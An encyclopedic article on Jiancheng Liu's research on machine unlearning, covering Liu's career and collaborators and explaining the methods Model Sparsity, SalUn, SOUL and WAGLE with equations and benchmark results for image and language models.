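# Jiancheng Liu's work on machine unlearning in image and language models

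## Education, career and collaborators

Jiancheng Liu is a machine learning researcher who has published mostly on machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data, or so that it loses a certain ability. Liu came to Michigan State University in 2023 and joined the OPTML (Optimization and Trustworthy Machine Learning) Group, which the computer scientist Sijia Liu leads. Jiancheng Liu then co-wrote nine conference papers on unlearning between 2023 and 2025, all with Sijia Liu as last author. The papers cover image classifiers, image generators and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

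### What unlearning means and how to measure it

Machine unlearning began as a problem in privacy law. Under the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask a company to delete a record, but a model that learned from the record may still hold traces of it. Sijia Liu's 2023 workshop slides, *Empowering Machine Unlearning through Model Sparsity*, cite a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang on making systems forget. Later uses include undoing the damage from poisoned training data, stopping an image generator from producing nudity, and removing copyrighted text from an LLM.

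The training set, D, consists of a forget set, D_f, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, D_r, on which the model should perform as before. Training on all of D produces the original model, θ_o, and the task is to turn it into an unlearned model, θ_u.

Exact unlearning means discarding θ_o and training a new model from scratch on D_r alone. Researchers use this new model as the standard of comparison because it was never trained on the forget set. But every deletion request would require another full training run, which is rarely practical for a large model. Approximate unlearning starts from θ_o and applies an update that takes less compute, such as a little extra training. It aims to produce a model close to the one retraining would have produced.

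How close is close enough depends on what one measures. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, argued that a single score gives too narrow a view, and settled on five for image classifiers:

- Unlearning accuracy is the unlearned model's error rate on the forget set, or 1 − Acc(D_f).
- Remaining accuracy is the share of the retain set that the model still classifies correctly.
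- Test accuracy is the same share for fresh images that belong to neither set. When the forget set is a whole class, test images of that class do not count.
- The membership inference score comes from an attack that guesses, from the model's confidence in its answers, whether an image was in the training data. The score is the share of the forget set that the attack takes for images outside the training data.
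- Running time is how long the method takes to produce the unlearned model.

A high unlearning accuracy is not good in itself. The aim is to match the retrained model, whatever that model happens to score.

In one experiment from the same paper, the task was to forget a random tenth of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network retrained without those images had an unlearning accuracy of only 5.41%, meaning that it still classified about 95% of them correctly, much as it did with the test images (94.42%), because forgetting a particular photograph of a horse does not stop a model from recognising horses. A method that pushed unlearning accuracy to 100% here would have damaged the model and made it behave very differently from a retrained one.

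The membership inference score for the retrained network was 13.12%, so the attack wrongly classified nearly nine in ten of these unseen images as training data. On its own, the score is weak evidence about privacy, and it is useful mainly as a target for the approximate methods.

Fine-tuning, the simplest of those methods, continues to train the original model on the retain set for a few rounds. It took 2.33 minutes, compared with 42.15 for retraining. Its unlearning accuracy (6.83%) and membership inference score (14.97%) were near the targets, but test accuracy fell by about four points to 90.13%, and remaining accuracy fell from 100% to 96.61%.

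Fine-tuning did far worse when the forget set was an entire class. The retrained network misclassified every image of that class, as it should, because it had been trained without it. The fine-tuned network misclassified only 22.53% of them, so it still recognised more than three quarters of the images it should have forgotten. Its remaining accuracy was 99.87% and its test accuracy 94.31%, both within about half a point of the retrained network, so those two measures alone would have made the unlearning look nearly perfect.

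These measures suit classifiers, whose answers are either right or wrong. For image generators, the goal is usually concept erasure, the removal of a style, an object or a kind of content. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) required the model to stop producing the unwanted content while keeping its other images as good as before. For LLMs, *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates how thoroughly the model has lost the unwanted knowledge from its utility, meaning how well it still does everything else. The exact tests for LLMs vary by benchmark.

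### From Tsinghua to Michigan State

The fullest account of Liu's career is Liu's own CV. It is undated but probably from about May 2024, because it lists a preprint from that April and omits one of Liu's from late May.

In 2014, Liu won a gold medal at China's National Olympiad in Informatics, placing 13th among 61,176 entrants. Liu then studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing from 2015 to 2020, earning a Bachelor of Engineering in the Yao Class, a selective computer science programme under Andrew Yao. Liu held three research internships during the degree. The first was at Megvii, a Beijing computer-vision company, in 2016 and 2017, and a workshop paper on locating facial landmarks dates from then. In 2018 Liu worked with Kilian Weinberger and Gao Huang at Cornell, and with Wojciech Matusik at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

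Matusik is the last author of Liu's best-documented early paper, *ChainQueen* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which is not about unlearning. Yuanming Hu was the first author, and the title page marks Liu and Andrew Spielberg as equal contributors. The paper, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2019, describes a physical simulator for soft robots. The simulator treats a soft body as a cloud of particles. At each time step it transfers their mass and momentum to a grid, calculates velocities there, and transfers these back to the particles. Because every step is differentiable, the program can also run the calculation backwards to find gradients, which show how a small change in the robot's controller would alter where the robot ends up. In one test, this produced a working controller for a two-dimensional walker within 20 minutes. A standard reinforcement learning method, which had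 no access to the gradients, was still choosing nearly random actions after more than four hours.

ChainQueen's code drew on Taichi, an open-source graphics library. Liu later worked as a research engineer at Taichi Graphics Technology in Beijing in 2021 and 2022, and co-wrote a 2022 preprint on teaching simulated bodies to move using similar methods.

Jiancheng Liu moved to Michigan State in spring 2023. The CV lists a Master of Science in computer science and engineering there, still in progress when the CV was written, with Sijia Liu as adviser. It also lists a 2024 research internship at IBM Research Almaden in San Jose, California.

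Liu's present role is unknown. An undated GitHub profile lists Liu as a graduate student in the OPTML Group who was "planning to enroll as a doctoral student in 2025" and open to offers. No public record found for this period shows that Liu enrolled or completed the master's degree. The last reasonably firm evidence is the October 2024 preprint of *Simplicity Prevails*, which gives Michigan State as Liu's affiliation. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, but publication can come long after the work, and an affiliation on a title page may not be current. Sijia Liu's CV of April 2026 marks Jiancheng Liu as a supervised student author, but only beside papers from 2023 and 2024.

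Several researchers share the name Jiancheng Liu, so searching by name does not help much. The *Jiancheng Liu* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the unlearning papers alongside work on drone teams, waterborne disease and the electrical grounding of high-speed trains, and includes a warning that it is not the record of one person. An employer taken from such a page could easily be someone else's.

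### Collaborators and joint papers

Sijia Liu is the one collaborator who appears throughout this work. Sijia Liu completed a doctorate at Syracuse University in 2016, spent three years at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, moved to Michigan State in 2021 and became an associate professor in July 2025. Sijia Liu's link with IBM continues, and IBM researchers co-wrote several of the unlearning papers.

Of the students, Jinghan Jia co-wrote the most unlearning papers with Liu, seven of the nine. Their first, *Model Sparsity*, studies whether removing most of a network's weights makes forgetting easier. They later co-wrote *WAGLE*, which identifies the weights in an LLM that matter for unlearning, and *SOUL*, which applies second-order optimization, a method that uses the curvature of the loss, to LLM unlearning. Jia's homepage, written in the third year of a doctorate under Sijia Liu, lists unlearning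 and AI alignment as research interests. A November 2025 notice on a copy of the OPTML Group's homepage congratulates Jia on being selected for Anthropic's fellowship programme for AI safety research.

According to Liu's CV, Liu mentored Chongyu Fan when Fan was an undergraduate at Huazhong University of Science and Technology. Fan came to Michigan State as a visiting student in 2023 and later stayed on as a graduate student. The two share five of the papers. Fan is listed first and Liu second on three of them: *SalUn*, which limits unlearning to selected weights; *Challenging Forgets* (2024), which looks for the data that is hardest to forget; and *Simplicity Prevails*, which drops the comparison with the original model from an LLM unlearning method.

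Yihua Zhang and Yimeng Zhang are easy to confuse in publication lists that print only initials. Yihua Zhang co-wrote six of the nine papers with Liu and led *UnlearnCanvas*, a collection of stylised images for testing concept erasure. Yimeng Zhang co-wrote four and led *To Generate or Not?*, an attack on image generators after unlearning, and *Defensive Unlearning*, an attempt to harden them against such attacks.

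The table follows the published author order given in *Publications*, the list on Sijia Liu's website, with full names from dblp. Jiancheng Liu's CV puts Jiancheng Liu first on *Model Sparsity*, *SalUn* and *Challenging Forgets*, while the published versions list him second. Equal contributors often swap places like this on their own CVs.

| Paper | Venue | Authors as published, up to Liu | Marks of equal contribution |
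|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Sparsity* | NeurIPS 2023 (spotlight) | Jia, Liu | Jia and Liu |
| *SalUn* | ICLR 2024 (spotlight) | Fan, Liu | Fan and Liu |
| *Challenging Forgets* | ECCV 2024 | Fan, Liu | Fan and Liu, in Liu's CV only |
| *To Generate or Not?* | ECCV 2024 | Yimeng Zhang, Jia, Xin Chen, Aochuan Chen, Yihua Zhang, Liu | Yimeng Zhang and Jia |
| *SOUL* | EMNLP 2024 | Jia, Yihua Zhang, Yimeng Zhang, Liu | None listed |
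| *UnlearnCanvas* | NeurIPS 2024 (datasets track) | Yihua Zhang, Fan, Yimeng Zhang, Yuguang Yao, Jia, Liu | None listed |
| *WAGLE* | NeurIPS 2024 | Jia, Liu | None listed |
| *Defensive Unlearning* | NeurIPS 2024 | Yimeng Zhang, Xin Chen, Jia, Yihua Zhang, Fan, Liu | None listed |
| *Simplicity Prevails* | NeurIPS 2025 | Fan, Liu | Fan, Liu and Licong Lin |

"None listed" is weak evidence, because the website's list also has no mark beside *SalUn*, whose title page states that Fan and Liu contributed equally.

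Two further preprints from 2024, *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* and *Forget Vectors at Play*, list a Jiancheng Liu as a coauthor with OPTML members. This is very probably the same person, though neither preprint is among the 14 papers on Liu's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

Besides unlearning, Liu's joint papers at Michigan State cover training networks without computing gradients directly, choosing which data to keep for transfer learning, and working out from a manipulated image which model the attacker was targeting. As a student, Liu helped organize a tutorial on this last subject, "Reverse Engineering of Deceptions", at the computer vision conference CVPR in Vancouver in June 2023. Liu also co-organized the second AdvML Frontiers workshop at the ICML conference in Honolulu that year, and a CVPR tutorial on machine unlearning in computer vision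 in Seattle in 2024.

Liu's CV lists no essays, invited talks or interviews, and the GitHub profile mentions only an interest in "scalable and trustworthy AI". The only recorded views on AI safety are in jointly written papers. *SalUn* presents unlearning as a tool for trust and safety, and *Simplicity Prevails* lists cyberattacks and bioweapons among the things unlearning might keep LLMs from helping to create. But *Simplicity Prevails* also notes that attackers can recover supposedly lost knowledge, sometimes by retraining a model on a small part of the forget set, and the full title of *To Generate or Not?* warns that unlearned image generators are still easy to push into producing unsafe images "for now". Each of these papers has six to eight authors, so it is impossible to say how much of any judgement in them is Liu's own.

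## Choosing which weights to change in image models

An image classifier stores what it has learned in millions of numerical weights, and ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. Liu's first two unlearning papers reduce the number of weights that unlearning can change. *Model Sparsity* removes most of the weights before unlearning starts. *SalUn* keeps every weight but lets only some change, an idea that *WAGLE* later applied to language models.

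### Pruning before unlearning

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero. Jia and colleagues mostly used one-shot magnitude pruning, which zeroes a chosen share of a trained network's weights, starting with the smallest. A network that is 95% sparse has one weight in twenty left. ResNet-18, a common image network, scored 94.83% on CIFAR-10 test images after retraining without one class, and still scored 91.80% when it was also 95% sparse.

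The recipe is to prune first and then run an existing approximate method on the remaining weights. Besides fine-tuning, Jia and colleagues tried three such methods:

- Gradient ascent changes the weights in whatever direction makes the model worse on the forget set.
- Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the weights, using an estimate of how much each one matters to the retain set.
- Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed if the forget set had never been there.

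The pruning method also matters, because the pattern of weights a pruned network keeps can reveal information about the forget set. Iterative magnitude pruning, which repeatedly prunes and retrains the network, finds the most accurate sparse networks, but it depends heavily on the forget set. With this method, unlearning got worse as the network got sparser.

Why should having fewer weights help? The theoretical argument concerns gradient ascent on a single training example. Training is a long series of small steps, each following the gradient of the loss on some of the data. To remove an example, gradient ascent reverses the step that the example caused. But the example also had an indirect effect, since every later step started from a slightly different place, and reversing one step does not undo that. The leftover is the unlearning error, e(m), and Jia and colleagues bound it as follows:

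e(m) = O( η² · t · ‖m ⊙ (θ_t − θ_init)‖₂ · σ(m) )

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and t is the number of steps. The weight mask m has a 1 for each weight kept after pruning and a 0 for each weight removed. ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so the third factor is the distance between the remaining weights' starting values, θ_init, and their trained values, θ_t. The last factor, σ(m), is the largest curvature of the loss among the remaining weights, or roughly how fast the gradient changes as those weights change. Pruning more weights leaves fewer to add to the distance and fewer over which to take the largest curvature, so the bound shrinks if nothing else changes.

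However, pruning also changes the path along which the network trains, and the few remaining weights may move further than they would have in the full network. The bound also leaves out higher powers of η, and because it is only an upper limit, it can fall without the error falling. The argument is a good reason to try pruning, but the case for pruning rests on experiments.

The table shows each method's gap to a retrained network of the same sparsity, in percentage points, averaged over unlearning accuracy, membership inference score, remaining accuracy and test accuracy. All results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

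| Method | One class, full network | One class, 95% sparse | Random tenth, full network | Random tenth, 95% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 25.78 | 11.50 | 2.74 | 1.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.12 | 6.41 | 4.26 | 3.05 |
| Fisher forgetting | 5.32 | 1.98 | 5.08 | 4.50 |
| Influence unlearning | 5.41 | 1.10 | 4.07 | 3.08 |

Pruning narrowed every gap. Fine-tuning improved most, misclassifying 73.64% of the images in the forgotten class, more than three times as many as on the full network. The gaps don't include all the accuracy lost to pruning, because the sparse retrained network is about three points less accurate on test images than the full one when the task is to forget a class. The benefit also varies between networks. On VGG-16, an older design, pruning raised fine-tuning's unlearning accuracy for a whole class only from 28.00% to 34.94%.

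### Adding a sparsity penalty

Jia and colleagues' other method needs no separate pruning step. It fine-tunes the full network on the retain set with an added penalty on the size of the weights:

θ_u = argmin over θ of [ L(θ; D_r) + γ‖θ‖₁ ]

L is the usual training loss, ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, and γ sets how heavily that sum counts. The penalty pushes weights towards zero unless they help the network fit the retain set. It worked best when γ started high and fell steadily, so that the network shed weights early and then recovered some accuracy.

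When forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10, this version reached an unlearning accuracy of 5.35% and a membership inference score of 12.71%, both within half a point of the retrained network's. It took about as long as plain fine-tuning. Its test accuracy was 91.26%, about three points below the retrained network's, and fell to 87.30% with a constant γ.

When the task was to forget a whole class, the method misclassified every image in it. The 77% improvement over fine-tuning reported in the paper's abstract comes from this result. The method also worked on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where it misclassified 99.85% of a forgotten class and took 2.87 hours instead of 26.18. It fell further short of the retrained network when forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Its membership inference score there was 36.80%, compared with 49.80% for the retrained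 network.

Jia and colleagues also tested unlearning for two purposes that have little to do with privacy. In the first test, an attacker had added a small patch to a tenth of the training images and changed their labels, so that the patch would later trigger a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on the clean images weakened the attack, especially at 90% sparsity, and the penalty method also did. In the second, they used the penalty method to remove 300 ImageNet classes before reusing the network to identify pet breeds. Accuracy rose slightly, from 85.70% to 86.26%. Retraining achieved about the same accuracy but took twice as long.

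### SalUn: freezing the less relevant weights

Sparsity can reduce accuracy, and it is hard to know which weights to remove from a large image generator. Fan and colleagues wanted one method that would work for both classifiers and generators without removing any weights. They borrowed the idea of a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer, and applied it to weights.

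SalUn first measures the original model's loss on the forget set, ℓ_f, and calculates the gradient of that loss for every weight. A large gradient means that a small change to the weight would strongly affect how the model handles the forget set. Comparing the size of each gradient with a threshold, γ (unrelated to the penalty above), gives the mask:

m_S = 1( |∇_θ ℓ_f(θ; D_f)| ≥ γ ), calculated at θ = θ_o

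The function 1(·) gives 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The unlearned model is then

θ_u = m_S ⊙ (θ_o + Δθ) + (1 − m_S) ⊙ θ_o

where Δθ is the change that unlearning makes.

For example, in a network with four weights whose gradients have sizes 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.05, a threshold of 0.25 gives the mask (1, 0, 1, 0). If the original weights are (2.0, −1.0, 0.5, 3.0) and a training step would change them by (−0.2, +0.3, +0.1, −0.4), the new weights are (1.8, −1.0, 0.6, 3.0), because the mask blocks the changes to the second and fourth weights. The threshold here is the median of the four gradient sizes. Fan and colleagues use the median by default, which lets half the weights change. SalUn calculates the mask only once, so a weight frozen at the start stays frozen.

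The mask only settles which weights may change. To decide how they change, SalUn uses random labelling, an older method that trains the model to give wrong answers on the forget set. For a classifier, it chooses Δθ to minimise

E over D_f, with y′ ≠ y, of [ℓ_CE(θ_u; x, y′)] + α · E over D_r of [ℓ_CE(θ_u; x, y)]

E means an average, and ℓ_CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. The first term trains the model to predict a random wrong label, y′, for each image x in the forget set. The second keeps training it on the correct labels, y, of the retain set, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

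The generators in these experiments are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time until an image appears, guided by a prompt. At each step the network predicts the noise, ε_θ(x_t | c), in a noisy image x_t for a concept c. Here SalUn minimises

E over D_f, with c′ ≠ c, of [‖ε_θu(x_t | c′) − ε_θu(x_t | c)‖²] + β · ℓ_MSE(θ_u; D_r)

To forget airplanes, for instance, SalUn adds noise to a picture of an airplane and trains the network to make the same prediction for "airplane" as for a mismatched concept, such as "car". The second term, weighted by β, is the ordinary diffusion training loss on the retain set.

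### SalUn's results in 2023

When the task was to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training images, SalUn's average gap to retraining was 1.15 points, compared with 2.26 for the sparsity penalty and 3.78 for fine-tuning. SalUn took 2.66 minutes, compared with 43.29 for retraining. When the task was to forget half the training images, SalUn's gap grew to 2.65 points and the sparsity penalty's to 5.72. Both methods had a gap of 0.56 points when forgetting a whole class.

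These averages leave out some trade-offs. For the random tenth, the sparsity penalty came closer than SalUn to the retrained network's unlearning accuracy, but lost more accuracy on other images. When forgetting half the data, SalUn had an unlearning accuracy of 7.75%, against 7.91% for retraining. That 0.16-point difference is apparently the "0.2% gap" in the paper's abstract. In the same test, SalUn's remaining accuracy was almost six points below the retrained network's.

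For forgetting a random tenth of the data, random labelling had an average gap of 7.15 points without the mask, and adding the mask reduced it by about six. Most of that reduction came from the membership inference score, which was 37.36% without the mask and 14.39% with it, compared with 12.88% for the retrained network. The mask barely changed the gap for gradient ascent, which went from 4.12 to 4.06. For half the data, the paper gives two different gaps for random labelling without the mask, 6.65 and 4.95, and the lower one seems to come from a row copied from the random-tenth test. SalUn's gap of 2.65 is smaller than both.

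The share of frozen weights also matters. A diffusion model stopped generating airplanes when only 10% of its weights were frozen, but its images of other things got worse, and it still generated airplanes when 90% were frozen.

For image generation, Fan and colleagues compared SalUn with two earlier methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) and Forget-Me-Not. They used each method to make Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model, forget ten kinds of object, one at a time. According to a separate classifier, the forgotten object was absent from an average of 99.82% of SalUn's images, 99.40% of ESD's and 42.54% of Forget-Me-Not's. Retraining Stable Diffusion would have taken too much computation, so they could not compare these figures with a retrained model's. On a small CIFAR-10 diffusion model, where retraining was possible, SalUn's image quality was close to the retrained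 model's and clearly better than ESD's.

To remove nudity, they used 800 generated images of nude people as the forget set and 800 of clothed people as the retain set. They then tested the model on a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. SalUn's model produced the fewest images with nudity in every category that an automatic detector counted. Nobody had written these prompts to defeat SalUn, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would withstand a determined attacker. *UnlearnCanvas* later scored SalUn on a wider range of styles and objects.

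### The objection to wrong labels

He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning*, objected that random labelling replaces knowledge with false information instead of removing it. A network retrained without a random forget set still recognises most of the horses in that set. SalUn might train the network to label one of those horses a truck, which conflicts with what it learns from the horses in the retain set. The network can fit both by memorising that photograph with its false label.

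In their experiments, accuracy on the forget set fell below the retrained network's and kept falling as training continued. A user could stop at the right moment, but finding that moment requires the retrained network, which approximate unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. They argued that a mask like SalUn's can limit the damage, but only with careful tuning.

An unlearned network can match a retrained one on one measure but differ on another. With 1% of CIFAR-100 to forget, He and colleagues tuned SalUn until it classified 74.60% of the forget set correctly, close to the retrained network's 75.32%. Their membership inference attack then classified 22.02% of the forget set as training data, compared with 55.24% for the retrained network, which was never trained on those images. This unusually low rate could help an attacker work out what someone had asked to delete.

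Their alternative, NatMU, blends each image in the forget set with retained images from other classes and gives the blends the retained images' correct labels. It scored 41.72% on the same attack, which is much closer to retraining's score than SalUn's was, though a clear gap remains.

SalUn's results partly support the objection. The mask mostly fixed the membership inference score on CIFAR-10, but when the forget set was a random tenth of CIFAR-100, Fan and colleagues reported a score of 70.79% for SalUn and 51.00% for retraining. The score is the share of forget-set images that the attack judges were not in the training data, so SalUn's higher score means it forgot too much. Its test accuracy was also more than six points lower than retraining's. The objection is weaker when the forget set is a whole class, because a retrained network also gets all of those images wrong.

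### How both methods fared in later comparisons

Other researchers have since used SalUn and the sparsity penalty as baselines. The comparisons below all come from papers proposing rival methods. Their authors had an incentive to tune their own methods well, so the baselines may look worse than they should.

A 2025 journal paper by He and colleagues found an average gap of 13.81 points for SalUn on a random tenth of CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, compared with 4.47 for plain fine-tuning. They averaged different measures than Fan and colleagues did, so the 13.81 can't be compared directly with SalUn's original 1.15, but the ranking of the two methods is reversed.

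In *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both of Liu's methods on forgetting roughly a tenth of the training images. The table shows the percentage of the images to be forgotten that each model still classified correctly. A result is better the closer it is to the retrained model's.

| Data and network | Original | Retrained | Sparsity penalty | SalUn |
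|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 98.34 | 81.24 | 86.52 | 92.26 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 99.40 | 58.72 | 96.94 | 98.36 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 98.16 | 90.78 | 96.12 | 98.40 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 99.36 | 78.39 | 98.74 | 97.30 |

Here both methods forgot too little. Outside CIFAR-10, they left accuracy on the forget set within about three points of the original model's. One likely reason is that these networks had memorised more than Fan and colleagues' networks. The original CIFAR-10 network classified 98% of the forget set correctly but only 81% of test images, whereas Fan and colleagues' retrained network scored 94% on test images, which left much less memorisation to undo. Stronger settings might also have made both methods forget more. The time savings were smaller too. On CIFAR-10, SalUn took 87 seconds and the sparsity penalty took 66, compared with 230 for retraining.

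Both methods did better at forgetting a whole class. On photographs of ten celebrities, each reduced accuracy on the forgotten person to zero. On test images of the other nine, SalUn scored 87.56% and the sparsity penalty scored 76.00%, compared with 82.67% for the retrained network.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, studied unlearning when the retained data is no longer available. Their comparison leaves out the sparsity penalty, which needs that data for fine-tuning. The task was to forget four of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. With the retained data, SalUn had an average gap to retraining of 0.90 points and took 450 seconds, about half as long as retraining. Without that data, SalUn took 15 seconds, but the gap rose to 8.29 points and test accuracy on the other classes was about eight points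 below the retrained network's.

Random labelling without a mask did slightly better than SalUn in both cases, with gaps of 0.62 and 6.85. This counts against SalUn because the mask is its main addition to random labelling. The large benefit that Fan and colleagues found from the mask on CIFAR-10 may depend on the network, the data or the tuning. SalUn still looks dependable for removing a whole class when the retained data is available, but for scattered images it has forgotten too much in some tests and almost nothing in others.

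### Changing the labels or the input instead

Two 2024 preprints with Liu as a middle author do not rely on choosing weights. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* combines gradient ascent with smoothed labels, which spread some of the probability over several classes instead of putting all of it on one. *Forget Vectors at Play* leaves the weights unchanged and adds the same small pattern, the "forget vector", to every image the classifier receives. The weights still hold whatever the network learned from the forget set, so anyone with a copy can recover its old behaviour by leaving the pattern out.

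## Unlearning in language models

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible response y a probability, π_θ(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. Training lowers the loss, −log π_θ(y|x), on the text in the training set, which makes that text more likely. Unlearning has to make some of it unlikely again without damaging everything else. Most methods do this by minimising the sum of two losses:

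ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + λ · ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

The forget loss, ℓ_f, pushes the model away from the forget set. The retain loss, ℓ_r, is the usual training loss on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between the two. Liu co-wrote three papers that each change one part of this procedure. *SOUL* changes the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *WAGLE* changes which weights can be updated, and *Simplicity Prevails* changes the forget loss.

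### Why gradient ascent breaks a language model

The simplest forget loss is the training loss with its sign reversed, log π_θ(y|x). Minimising it is called gradient ascent. This loss has no lower limit. Cutting a response's probability from 1 to 0.01 lowers it by 4.6, and cutting the probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers it by another 4.6, even though the response was already very unlikely. Ordinary training slows down as the predictions improve, because the gradient shrinks. In gradient ascent the gradient stays about the same size however unlikely the response becomes, so training keeps changing weights that also hold the model's grammar and general knowledge.

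In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) called the result catastrophic collapse. They measured it on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Researchers train a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. TOFU's "model utility" combines scores on the remaining authors, real authors and world facts. Its "forget quality" is a p-value from a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten authors. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two, which Zhang and colleagues count as meaningful forgetting.

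In tests of forgetting 5% or 10% of the authors, gradient ascent never reached a forget quality of 0.05. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell sharply, and the model began to write gibberish. In a later run by Fan and colleagues, gradient ascent reduced model utility from 0.62 to zero when forgetting 5% of the authors. Adding the retain loss, a combination called GradDiff, kept utility at 0.56, but forget quality stayed at practically zero.

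### SOUL: changing the optimizer

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, started from influence unlearning, one of the methods that *Model Sparsity* had tested on image classifiers. That method uses formulas called influence functions to estimate the effect of leaving out the forget set, and applies the result as a single update:

θ_u ≈ θ_o + H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ_o; D_f)

H is the Hessian, a table of the loss's curvature for every pair of weights. The update has the same form as a step of Newton's method, which minimises a loss by repeatedly subtracting H⁻¹ times the gradient, except that it adds this term to increase the loss on the forget set. A single large step relies on an approximation that holds only near θ_o. Jia and colleagues reasoned that many small steps, each with a new estimate of the curvature, should be more accurate.

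A model with seven billion weights has far too many pairs for anyone to compute H in full. SOUL therefore uses Sophia, an optimizer designed for training language models, which estimates only one curvature value per weight:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η · clip( m_t / max{γh_t, ε}, 1 )

Here m_t is a running average of the gradient, h_t is a running average of the curvature, γ is a scaling constant and ε prevents division by zero. The clip function keeps each result between −1 and 1. Suppose γ is 1 and three weights all have an average gradient of 0.1, with curvatures of 2, 0.2 and 0.01. Dividing gives 0.05, 0.5 and 10, and clipping cuts the last to 1. Weights therefore change less where the loss curves sharply and more where it is nearly flat. With GradDiff, SOUL uses these steps to increase the loss on the forget set and decrease it on the retain set.

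The table shows the percentage of questions Llama2-7B-chat answered correctly after forgetting 10% of TOFU's authors. "First-order" means an optimizer that uses only gradients. Preference optimization (PO) trains the model to answer questions about the forgotten authors with a refusal such as "I don't know". NPO is a loss discussed below.

| Loss and optimizer | Forgotten authors | Remaining authors | Real authors | World facts |
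|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.25 | 85.75 | 89.00 | 86.32 |
| GradDiff, first-order | 72.75 | 76.50 | 71.00 | 79.49 |
| GradDiff, SOUL | 10.25 | 72.25 | 78.00 | 82.05 |
| PO, first-order | 37.00 | 82.75 | 90.00 | 84.62 |
| PO, SOUL | 28.75 | 82.75 | 90.00 | 86.32 |
| NPO, first-order | 16.00 | 80.75 | 85.00 | 82.91 |
| NPO, SOUL | 16.00 | 81.25 | 89.00 | 85.47 |

The optimizer made a large difference to GradDiff, which had barely worked before, and a small one to NPO. The table has no retrained model, so it can't show whether 10% is the right score or too low. Jia and colleagues also report a "forget quality" of 1.00 for GradDiff with SOUL, but their measure differs from TOFU's. Theirs is one minus a p-value, and it rises as the model's behaviour on the forgotten authors diverges from its behaviour on the remaining ones, so a broken model can score well. When asked about a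 forgotten author's book, the GradDiff model trained with SOUL printed a row of opening brackets, whereas a retrained model would probably have invented a plausible title.

On a second task, removing the text of the Harry Potter books from Llama2-7B, SOUL again reduced overlap with the original text on most measures. Accuracy on general questions fell by about one point with PO and 0.7 with NPO.

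A later comparison in *SIMU* (2025), which proposes a rival method, supports the claim about forgetting. First-order GradDiff scored 0.56 and 0.20 on two measures of the knowledge remaining in Llama2-7B, while the second-order version scored 0.02 and 0. The overall score, which also counts utility and privacy, rose only from 0.586 to 0.607. SIMU's method scored 0.659.

Jia and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully tested whether SOUL's forgetting lasts, or how SOUL performs on models with more than seven billion weights. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) ranks optimizers by how much gradient information they use and reports that lower-ranked ones often make unlearning harder to undo. Optimizers that use no gradients made models forget less precisely, but the forgetting held up well when someone later altered the weights. SOUL's optimizer ranks near the top, so its thorough forgetting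 may also be fragile.

### WAGLE: choosing which weights to update

Pruning had helped image classifiers forget, so *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu et al., 2024) first tried a pruning method for choosing which weights of a language model to update. Forgetting got sharply worse as fewer weights were updated. Pruning methods keep the weights that matter most to general performance, without using the forget set.

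WAGLE scores each weight by asking two things at once. If the weight changed slightly, and the rest of the model then readjusted to do as well as possible on the retain set, how much would the forget loss change? This is a bi-level optimization problem, because the answer depends on the solution to another optimization problem, the readjustment. Solving it exactly for every weight would be hopeless. Jia and colleagues assumed that the retain loss has the same curvature, γ, for every weight, and obtained a formula that needs only two gradients:

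S_i ∝ g_f,i · ( θ_o,i − g_r,i / γ )

Here θ_o,i is the original value of weight i, and g_f,i and g_r,i are its gradients for the forget loss and the retain loss. Suppose γ is 1 and a weight of 0.5 has a forget gradient of 0.2. If its retain gradient is 0, its score is 0.1. If its retain gradient is 0.4, its score is 0.02, so WAGLE is more likely to freeze it. SalUn's mask uses only the forget gradient.

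The score depends heavily on γ. Jia and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁶ for TOFU, which multiplies the retain term by a million, and to 10⁴ for the Harry Potter task, which nearly removes that term. They justify these values by how closely each retain set resembles the original training data, but the resulting scores for the two tasks are very different measures.

WAGLE then updates the weights with the largest scores, ignoring sign. Updating between 80% and 95% of the weights usually worked best, so WAGLE freezes far fewer weights than SalUn does by default. Calculating the scores took about four minutes, compared with 30 for the unlearning itself.

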